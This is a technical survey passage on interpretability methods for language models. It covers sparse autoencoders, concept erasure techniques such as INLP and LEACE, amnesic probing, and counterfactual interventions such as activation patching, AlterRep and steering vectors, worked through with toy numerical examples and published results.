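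A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, like the one a linear probe reads. Several directions together form a subspace. Directions can be much more selective than neurons, but there are infinitely many, so researchers have to find them through training, for example by training a probe. Mueller and colleagues rate directions lower on faithfulness because training can find a direction that predicts the concept but that the network doesn't use. They add that researchers have hardly studied non-linear mediators, although some networks encode information in the length of a vector, whatever its direction.

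### Sparse-autoencoder features

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network encodes three concepts in an activation of two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so no intervention on it can isolate one of them.

Three detectors, one for each direction, can separate the concepts if they set negative results to zero. When only the second concept is present, its detector gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes 0. But when all three concepts are equally present, their directions cancel out to (0, 0) and no detector can recover the concepts. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

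A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn such detectors without labels. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues present, it turns an activation h into a much longer list of features f, then uses f to reconstruct the activation:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns the matrices W and the constants b by minimising

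‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the features)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Usually a person or another language model examines the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Davies and Khakzar note that this only moves the labelling work from the dataset to the features. Researchers can reuse a labelled probing dataset on any model, but they have to interpret the features again for every new model, layer or autoencoder. One SAE that Davies and Khakzar discuss had up to 34 million features, too many for people to check. Millière and Buckner warn that automatic labels can fit the most strongly activating inputs and still be wrong. They also note that researchers have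 no agreed way to measure whether an SAE has found features that the model uses.

Another drawback of using an SAE to test a particular concept is that its features may not include it, as Cirillo and colleagues point out. The comparisons that Mueller and colleagues cite also favour labelled data when it is available. In one study, removing SAE features reduced bias more effectively than removing neurons. In another, directions found with labels, for example by subtracting one average activation from another, worked significantly better than SAE features. The second result matters more to someone who already has a concept and labelled examples of it.

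### The cost of searching

The number of candidates often determines which units a researcher has enough compute to test. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. For each pair of inputs, testing every layer takes 32 runs, testing every head takes 1,024, and testing every neuron takes 131,072.

A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the indirect effects at once. It runs the model once on each input and once backwards to calculate how sensitive the output is to each component. The estimate is then

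indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂z)·(z(s′) − z(s))

This assumes that the output changes at the same rate all the way from z(s) to z(s′). In the first toy network above, the estimate for x is 2 × (−2) = −4, which is exact because the log-odds are linear. If m is the probability of "are" instead, the slope at (1, 1) is only 0.09, because the probability is already close to its maximum. The estimate is then −0.18, while the real effect is −0.68. Mueller and colleagues say that such estimates are not strictly causal, since nobody has changed the component. They are useful for choosing candidates on which to run the real intervention, though a shortlist can omit a component whose effect was badly underestimated.

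To find directions, researchers use training instead of searching one by one. Supervised methods include probes and learned alignments. Learned alignments look for the part of an activation that behaves like a variable in a proposed causal model. They require a hypothesis about how the network does the task and pairs of inputs that differ in only one variable. Unsupervised methods include SAEs and clustering, which groups components that behave similarly. Training an SAE can take more than a day on one high-end graphics processor, even for a model with fewer than a billion parameters. The features an SAE finds are only correlational, so researchers still have to measure their indirect effects.

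### How the surveys divide the field

The surveys classify the same techniques differently. Davies and Khakzar distinguish semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. Algorithmic interpretation mostly studies circuits, which are connected sets of components that together carry out some behaviour. The distinction is useful because a researcher could succeed at one task without succeeding at the other, for example by establishing that a model uses grammatical number without knowing how it finds the subject.

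*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two directions of research. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into components and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for components that correspond to it, as when they probe for grammatical number. The open problems the review lists for concept-based interpretability include choosing the probe's data and telling correlation from causation.

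Sharkey and colleagues think reverse engineering is necessary because networks may not use human concepts. For example, some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, and researchers understood only afterwards that its method was based on Fourier transforms.

Cirillo and colleagues group methods into four categories. In representation visualisation, researchers observe activations without changing them. Representation disentanglement separates activations into features, causal intervention changes activations, and circuit tracking connects the components that matter. Researchers can apply these in sequence, but some skip disentanglement and intervene directly on what they observed.

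| Survey | Main division | Where probes belong |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | The unit, and the method of finding it | A supervised search for directions |
| Millière and Buckner | Correlational methods and increasingly precise interventions | A correlational method that needs an intervention to support it |
| Davies and Khakzar | Representations and algorithms | Semantic interpretation |
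| Sharkey and colleagues | From components to roles, or from roles to components | Concept-based interpretability |
| Cirillo and colleagues | Observing, separating, intervening and tracing circuits | Representation visualisation |

Some differences are only in wording but can cause confusion. Cirillo and colleagues use "activation patching" for any replacement of an activation, including setting it to zero, while Millière and Buckner use it only for replacing an activation with one from another input. Mueller and colleagues called their subject "causal interpretability" in the 2024 version of their survey and "mechanistic interpretability" in the 2026 version.

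The surveys disagree more substantially about SAEs. Mueller and colleagues recommend them as a starting point for researchers who have no hypothesis and plenty of computing power. Millière and Buckner are more cautious because they think SAEs have a weaker theoretical basis than established interventions. Their caution seems justified for confirming a claim about a concept, but less so for coming up with one.

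The surveys also omit different things. Mueller and colleagues explain how to measure a mediator's influence, but say much less about what makes it represent one concept instead of another. Millière and Buckner discuss that question, but give little guidance on choosing between units or on how hard each is to search. Cirillo and colleagues don't cover erasure with probes or learned alignments, but they make clear that results can depend on the data, since a component that matters for one set of inputs may have almost no effect on another. Circuits can also change when researchers slightly adjust the threshold for including a component.

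Davies and Khakzar describe a problem that affects every choice of unit, which they call the Rashomon effect. If removing concept A and removing concept B change the output in the same way, researchers can't tell from the experiment which concept explains the behaviour. In some cases, removing a randomly chosen circuit has had an effect similar to removing the one researchers had identified. A comparison with random components is therefore worth including.

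### Matching the unit to the question

The recommendations in the surveys, together with the evidence above, suggest the following choices:

| Question | Unit | Technique | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where could the network be using this concept? | Whole layers | Train a probe at each layer | The probe reads the concept in a way that later layers could |
| Does the network use a concept that people can label? | A direction or small subspace | Find it with labels, then erase or change it | The concept is roughly linear, and the labels don't also fit a rival concept |
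| Does the network use this variable as a hypothesis predicts? | A subspace | Learned alignment | The training finds the variable in the network instead of creating it |
| How does information get from one word to another? | Attention heads | Replace or block each head | Other heads don't compensate |
| Which unexpected concepts affect the output? | SAE features | Train an SAE, then rank features by indirect effect | The SAE includes the concepts that matter, and people label them correctly |
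| What steps produce the behaviour? | A circuit | Test components and the connections between them | Each component has one role, and the threshold is sensible |
| Where should someone edit the model? | Layers or submodules | Test each one | The place with the largest effect is a good place to edit |

The last assumption sometimes fails. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which the locations that causal tests identified weren't always the best to edit.

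The surveys also use the example of a model that answers multiple-choice questions to show how the choice depends on the aim. Someone who wants to predict when the model will fail, and has no theory about why, should start with an unsupervised search for features. Someone who wants to correct particular wrong answers can test layers or submodules and edit the most promising ones. To find out whether the model represents truthfulness as an independent concept, a researcher should label examples and probe each layer. If the researcher can construct pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness, a learned alignment would be more precise.

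None of these three plans starts with neurons or attention heads, which Mueller and colleagues reserve mainly for small, artificial tasks where single components may have clear meanings, and for cases where training an SAE is impractical or likely to work badly. For a labelled concept such as grammatical number in a large model, a direction or small subspace is usually the better first choice.

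## Removing a concept from the activations

Erasure, which some papers call a nullifying intervention, removes the information about a concept from an activation without putting another value in its place. Testing for Use in Harding's sense requires an edit that removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged, and erasure methods have gradually got closer to doing that.

### Iterative nullspace projection

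A linear probe reads an activation h through a weighted sum, w·h. The probe's nullspace is the set of activations for which this sum is zero. Projecting h onto the nullspace moves it to the nearest point in that set:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

The probe then makes the same prediction for every input. A newly trained probe may still succeed, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, trains another probe on the result, and stops when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. In one test, a linear classifier perfectly separated the vectors of words with male and female associations, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP.

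In the toy network, the number probe uses only x, so the first projection takes (1, 1) to (0, 1). If y also tracks number, a second probe will detect this, and the second projection takes the activation to (0, 0).

| Quantity | (1, 1) | After one round: (0, 1) | After two rounds: (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number probe, P(plural) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tense probe, P(past) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
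| Network A, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Network B, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The first round disables network A, as it should, but it also disturbs the tense probe, as setting x to zero did earlier. (The KL divergence of 0.08 bits is about 0.06 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.) Network B fails only after the second round, when the activation no longer contains anything. A researcher who saw B fail couldn't tell whether it had needed the subject's number or something else.

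### Finding a better direction to remove

Each round of INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept. This is not always the direction whose removal does most to stop other probes. Four invented activations show the difference:

| Activation (x, y) | Subject | After one round of INLP | After removing the direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | plural | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | plural | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
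| (0, 1) | singular | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | singular | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) |

The difference x − y is 1 for both plural subjects and −1 for both singular ones, so a probe learns the weights (1, −1). After INLP removes that direction, a new probe can still classify three of the four activations correctly. A second round would prevent this, but it would reduce every activation to (0, 0). Removing the direction (1, 0) instead makes the activations for plural and singular subjects identical in one step.

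Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for such directions by setting up a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the probe's total loss on the projected activations P·h

The researcher chooses k beforehand, ideally the smallest number that works. For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between the activation and the concept. With a two-valued concept, this is the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. The first direction that INLP removes is generally different, so INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found no such formula for classification, so their algorithm, R-LACE, alternates between small improvements to the probe and to the projection.

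Mean projection removes the difference between the class averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at stopping linear classifiers from detecting the concept, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

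*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves a theorem that explains why mean projection works. If the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, then no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, and the converse also holds.

Equal averages are enough because cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's score. The average loss on the plural examples is therefore at least the loss at the average plural activation, and the same holds for the singular examples. If the two average activations are equal, the probe gives them the same score, so a constant guess could do just as well.

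For the converse, start from the best constant guess and give the probe a tiny weight vector w. If p is the proportion of plural examples, the change in the expected loss is approximately

−p(1 − p)·(plural average − singular average)·w

If the averages differ, a small w pointing from the singular average to the plural one makes this negative, so some linear probe predicts better than the constant guess.

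Many edits make the averages equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Let μ be the overall average activation, d the difference between the two class averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a two-valued concept, and provided Σ has an inverse, the edit is

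r(h) = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d]·d

The fraction measures how plural the activation is, using the weights of the best linear predictor. LEACE subtracts that amount along d. For the four activations above, it subtracts x − y from the first number, which turns (x, y) into (y, y). This moves the activations by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for removing the direction (1, 0) entirely.

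LEACE's edit is the smallest under every inner product, so it avoids the choice Park and colleagues had to make about how to measure lengths and angles. According to *MidSteer* (2026), deleting a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE in which the activations' components are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1.

The theorem is about expected loss, and some other measures can still reveal the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank examples better or worse than chance even when the group averages are equal. Accuracy can also differ from chance. Suppose the plural activations are −1, −1 and 2, and the singular ones are 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but labeling negative activations plural and positive ones singular classifies four of the six correctly.

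In practice, LEACE removes little besides the target concept. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies, after which a linear probe for gender did no better than chance. A classifier still predicted the person's profession with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before the erasure. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

### Amnesic probing

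In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT depends on the grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They erased one property at a time from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so BERT got about 94% right before any erasure.

They also ran two controls. Any large edit can do damage, so the first control removed the same number of directions at random. The second gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

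| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After returning the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
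| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries much better than chance, yet erasing this information didn't hurt the network's performance. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but erasing them had the largest effect. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses a property.

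That conclusion is right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It covers only six properties, and the effect of erasure always increased with the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because INLP tends to remove too much. This makes false effects more likely, so finding no effect is more convincing.

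The kind of damage also matters, because Harding's test for Use requires damage of an expected kind. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". One would expect such mistakes from a network that had lost information about parts of speech.

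#### The 2025 re-examination

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
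| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. INLP had removed up to 779 directions. For the 45 tags, it needed to remove 180 more directions than in the original study, which may be why the comparison with random removal now had the opposite result. The other two methods removed at most 45 directions, and every erasure did more damage than its random control. Returning the labels brought accuracy back to almost 97% in all these cases.

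So BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original study suggested. Erasing grammatical relations lowered its accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original study, compared with 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The ranking also changed, and the 45 part-of-speech tags now matter most. Two of the three researchers had helped propose mean projection, but LEACE came from a different group and gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute, but they warn that a few outliers can distort the class averages. They did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries.

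The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of larger models, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each layer's eraser on activations computed with the earlier erasers already applied, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser called SAL raised it to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech.

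Some of these results are hard to interpret even with LEACE. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by their frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that. The edits probably also pushed the activations into a range that later layers couldn't handle.

### Information that a linear eraser leaves behind

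INLP, R-LACE and LEACE are all designed to stop linear probes from detecting a concept. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small non-linear network could still tell the male and female words apart with 85.0% accuracy.

An extreme case is the earlier example where the concept is whether two independent numbers, a and b, have the same sign. The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of the concept, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged, and the next layer can still compute the concept from the product ab. A researcher who applied LEACE and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

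Something similar seems to happen in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had made much of the information linearly readable again. Finding no effect is therefore stronger evidence that the network doesn't use a concept when the concept is erased at the final layer, where only a linear step remains before the word scores, than when it is erased in the middle of the network.

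A general non-linear eraser may not be feasible. Some researchers have built erasers that defeat one family of non-linear probes, but these didn't work well against other families. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably defeating every possible probe without damaging the activation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing the concept would be at least as hard as decrypting it.

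### Damage to correlated concepts

Projection can also change concepts that it should leave alone. The toy projection to (0, 1) violates Harding's control condition. The earlier ablation to (0, 1.75) avoided this only because the tense probe's weights were known. LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but it may still change a particular control property.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that probe-based erasure can fail even in very favourable conditions. They assume that the concept and the network's main task have separate coordinates in the activation, and that the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every example correctly. They prove that a probe trained to maximise its margin (the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples) will still use the task's coordinates if these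 help with the hardest examples.

Suppose an activation is (m, p), where m encodes a person's profession and p their gender. The women in the data have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the men have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of p alone identifies gender. But the examples nearest the boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and m helps to separate them, so the probe with the largest margin gives m and p equal weight. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1). This replaces m with (m − p)/2, which is zero for the activation (1, 1).

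A network that predicts profession from the sign of m and ignores gender can only guess on (1, 1) after the projection, and its input for profession now depends partly on gender. Under amnesic probing, its loss of accuracy would count as evidence that it had been using gender. Kumar and colleagues also prove that further rounds of INLP can't undo this damage, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activation.

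They trained classifiers on examples with only one value of a concept, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing negation with INLP eventually reduced this classifier to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, but not when they were uncorrelated. Stopping INLP early is also unsafe. In a test with artificial text, a classifier that had ignored the concept had come to depend on it by the time accuracy began to fall.

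This is a serious objection to the original amnesic probing results. The random control doesn't address it, because random directions won't be tilted towards the main task as a probe's direction can be. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking an eraser on a network known not to use the concept. Their results also suggest breaking correlations in the data used to fit the eraser, as researchers do in a probe's training data.

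The objection applies less directly to methods based on averages. In the example above, the women's activations average (0, 2) and the men's average (0, −2), so mean projection and LEACE would remove p and leave m unchanged. But if more of the women than the men had a positive m, the averages would differ in m as well. By the equal-means theorem, an edit that defeats every linear probe would then have to change m too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE that limits this side effect by preserving the covariance between the activation and a chosen task label.

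### Judging erasure when concepts are correlated

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of correlation by redefining successful erasure. In its example, a language model writes only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. If someone erases exactly the part of the activation that encodes grammatical number, the rest still encodes which verb comes next. Since "go" is always singular here and "walk" always plural, the choice of verb reveals all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would mean erasing the choice of verb as well.

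They therefore split each activation into a concept part, which lies in the subspace meant to encode the concept, and a remainder. They then combine the remainder from one text with concept parts drawn from other texts, and calculate which words the model would predict. Mixing the parts in this way breaks the accidental correlation between them. The measure also uses the model's own predictions instead of a probe's, so researchers don't have to decide which probes to allow. Four conditions describe an ideal split:

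- Erasure: the remainder has no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the concept part has all the information about the concept.
- Containment: the concept part has no other information about the next word.
- Stability: the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for verb number in GPT-2 and Llama 2, then scored it on erasure, stability and encapsulation, where 1 is ideal. Erasure was 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2, and stability was about 1 in both. Encapsulation was only 0.52 and 0.55, so the concept part on its own carried about half of the information. They could control the number of the next verb by changing this part, but the same approach didn't work for grammatical gender in French. Across all their concepts, including opinions about food and service in restaurant reviews, erasure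 averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50.

This gives a fairer way to judge an erasure, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding the right subspace. LEACE still estimated the subspace from data in which the concept was correlated with other properties. Guerner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low scores come from those correlations or from information that the models encode non-linearly. Their measure also depends on mixed activations that no real text would produce, and the model may respond to them in unusual ways.

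## Giving a concept a different value

A counterfactual intervention changes an activation so that it encodes a different value of a concept. If a network uses grammatical number to choose a verb, changing the subject's encoded number from plural to singular should make the network prefer "is" to "are". Erasing a concept that the network uses should make its output worse, but this prediction is less specific and easier to satisfy, because many kinds of damage would do the same.

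Erasing number in toy network A lowered its probability of a plural verb from 0.95 to 0.50, but a network that had stopped working could also give 0.50. Setting number to singular should lower the probability far below 0.50. Random damage might do that for a few sentences, but it's unlikely to produce the opposite verb across many sentences. Setting a value can also correct a mistake, as in Harding's test for misrepresentation, and damage rarely does that.

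A change in the predicted direction is still not conclusive, because the edit might raise the score of "is" directly, without changing anything that later layers use as the subject's number.

### Copying the activation from another input

The simplest technique is activation patching, which replaces the activation for an input s with the activation for a matched input s′ that has the desired value:

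a(h(s)) = h(s′)

In an example from Millière and Buckner, a researcher copies one component's activation from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries something that helps to determine the answer. (Researchers can also replace only a learned part of an activation.)

The main assumption is that the two activations differ only in the concept. Harding points out that suitable pairs of inputs are mostly available in simple settings, such as sentences that differ in one pronoun. Her earlier objection that the network may misrepresent s′ applies even to a perfect pair.

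The toy network shows how this could mislead a researcher. One of its plural sentences had the activation (−0.5, 1), which network A misclassified as singular. Suppose the researcher copies this activation into a singular sentence whose own activation is (−1, 1). Network A's probability of a plural verb rises only from 0.05 to 0.18, so the researcher might conclude that the network hardly uses number. Harding considers the assumption more plausible when the network gives the expected output for s′, and checking that output would have excluded this source. But a correct output doesn't establish that the two activations match in every other property.

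### Reflecting the activation across a boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, a technique that needs no second input. It uses INLP to find several directions w that each predict the concept, then splits the activation into its components along those directions and a remainder h_N. With each w scaled to length 1, the two possible edits are

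h⁺ = h_N + α·(sum of |w·h|·w)

h⁻ = h_N − α·(sum of |w·h|·w)

Every probe that INLP found will classify h⁺ as having the concept and h⁻ as lacking it. The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α is 1, a component that already has the desired sign stays the same, and any other component flips across the probe's boundary to its mirror image. The main assumption is that the probes' directions contain the concept and nothing else.

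In the toy network, the number probe reads only x, so reflection takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1). This also disturbs the tense probe. Raising y to 2.5 at the same time prevents that:

| Quantity | Original: (1, 1) | Reflected: (−1, 1) | Tense kept steady: (−1, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number probe, P(plural) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tense probe, P(past) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Network A, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
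| Network B, P(plural verb) | 0.95 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| Distance moved | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Network A switches to the singular after either edit, as it should if it uses the number information in x, but Network B doesn't switch. The reflection changes the tense probe's prediction by 0.46 bits of KL divergence, compared with 0.08 bits when x was set to zero, because the activation moves twice as far. Keeping tense steady requires an even longer move, and longer moves are more likely to produce activations unlike those from real sentences.

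Increasing α makes the side effect worse. With α = 4, the reflection would move (1, 1) to (−4, 1), and the tense probe's output would fall to 0.04. If the model then produced a different verb, a researcher couldn't be sure whether the change in number or the change in tense had caused it.

### Following a gradient

A third technique changes the activation in small steps, each of which brings a probe's prediction g(h) closer to a target value q:

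h ← h − η·∇L(q, g(h))

L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activation, and η is the step size. For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient is (g(h) − q)·w, so every step moves the activation along w, and the steps shrink as the prediction approaches the target. In the toy network, this lowers x and leaves y unchanged, much as reflection does. With an MLP probe, the gradient can point in a different direction at each step, so the technique can also handle concepts that aren't represented linearly.

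The main assumption is that changing an activation so that the probe outputs a different value for the concept also changes the concept's value for the network. This is risky because two popular versions of the technique, FGSM and PGD, were first developed to fool image classifiers with tiny changes, and they may fool a probe in the same way.

Harding suggests adding a penalty to the loss for every control property Y:

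L = loss of the number probe against q + sum of λ_Y·(loss of each probe for Y against its original prediction)

The numbers λ_Y set the weight of each control property. With a large enough penalty for tense, the steps in the toy network would go from (1, 1) towards (−1, 2.5) instead of (−1, 1).

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, change a concept's value without a probe. To turn a singular subject into a plural one, they follow the gradient of the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". They prove that, at the final layer, no other step of the same length increases this difference more. Using only the score for "are" can fail, because the score for "is" may rise more.

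This ensures that the edit changes something the model uses, which makes the method attractive for controlling a model. But it is a nearly circular test of whether the model represents number. The method chooses whatever edit changes the verb, so the changed verb isn't evidence that the activation encoded number. In network B, for example, the method would change y, and the researcher would still need a probe to find out what y encodes.

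### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector v is the same for every input, and the edit simply adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average activation on inputs without it. The main assumption is that the same shift has the desired effect on every input and doesn't change other concepts. For example, the shift from (1, 1) to (−1, 2.5) adds −2 times (1, −0.75), which is the steering direction for number under Park and colleagues' definition.

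Adding a vector shifts a value instead of setting it. If an activation is already singular, with x = −1, the same vector would move it to x = −3, whereas reflection with α = 1 would leave it unchanged. The right strength therefore varies between inputs, and researchers usually try several.

### An early test on relative clauses

Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-authors developed AlterRep to test whether BERT follows English grammar when it predicts a verb. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause. The verb "is" stands outside that clause, so it has to agree with "skater", not "officers". If BERT uses the clause boundary as the grammar requires, an edit that encodes the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and an edit that encodes it as outside should make "are" less likely.

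The researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Some example sentences had nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising words. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions didn't reflect overt verb agreement. The researchers then hid the verb in new sentences and edited its activation at one layer at a time, using eight directions and α = 4. They measured the error as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are".

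| Edit and sentences | Prediction | Largest effect in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "inside the clause", nouns differ in number | More errors | Up 14 percentage points, at layer 7 |
| Towards "outside the clause", same sentences | Fewer errors | Down 2 points, at layer 6 |
| Towards "outside the clause", only sentences BERT got wrong | Fewer errors | Down 16 points, at layer 6 |
| Either edit, nouns agree in number or there is no relative clause | No change | No significant change |
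| Edits along random directions | No consistent pattern | Very small changes that fit none of the predictions |

The first result is the most convincing, because the error went in the predicted direction and stayed the same in sentences where the boundary shouldn't matter. The 2-point fall is weak evidence because its margin of error overlapped with the original error, which was only about 8% and so couldn't fall far. The 16-point fall resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation. But almost any disturbance tends to reduce the error on sentences chosen because the network got them wrong, so this result is persuasive only when compared with random edits on those same sentences.

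Classifiers detected the boundary accurately at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, which suggests that BERT encodes the boundary partly in a form shared across clause types. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that their method is linear and BERT isn't, so the edits could have failed in the other layers because of the method's limits.

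The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about language models, because BERT is tiny by current standards, but its design is still a good example of how to test for a concept. The researchers derived predictions from grammar in advance, including predictions of no effect, and an edit that merely damaged the network would probably not have matched them all. The main weakness is that AlterRep takes its directions from INLP, which can mix the target concept with correlated ones, as Kumar and colleagues showed.

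### Good detectors and poor steering vectors

AlterRep uses the same directions to detect a concept and to change it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions that are good for one purpose are also good for the other. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model.

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept receives a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure steering, the researchers changed the activations while the model answered unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

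| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods were about equally good at detection, but the linear probe was by far the worst of them at steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection without improving steering. So a detection score is a poor predictor of how well a direction will change the output, at least for these models.

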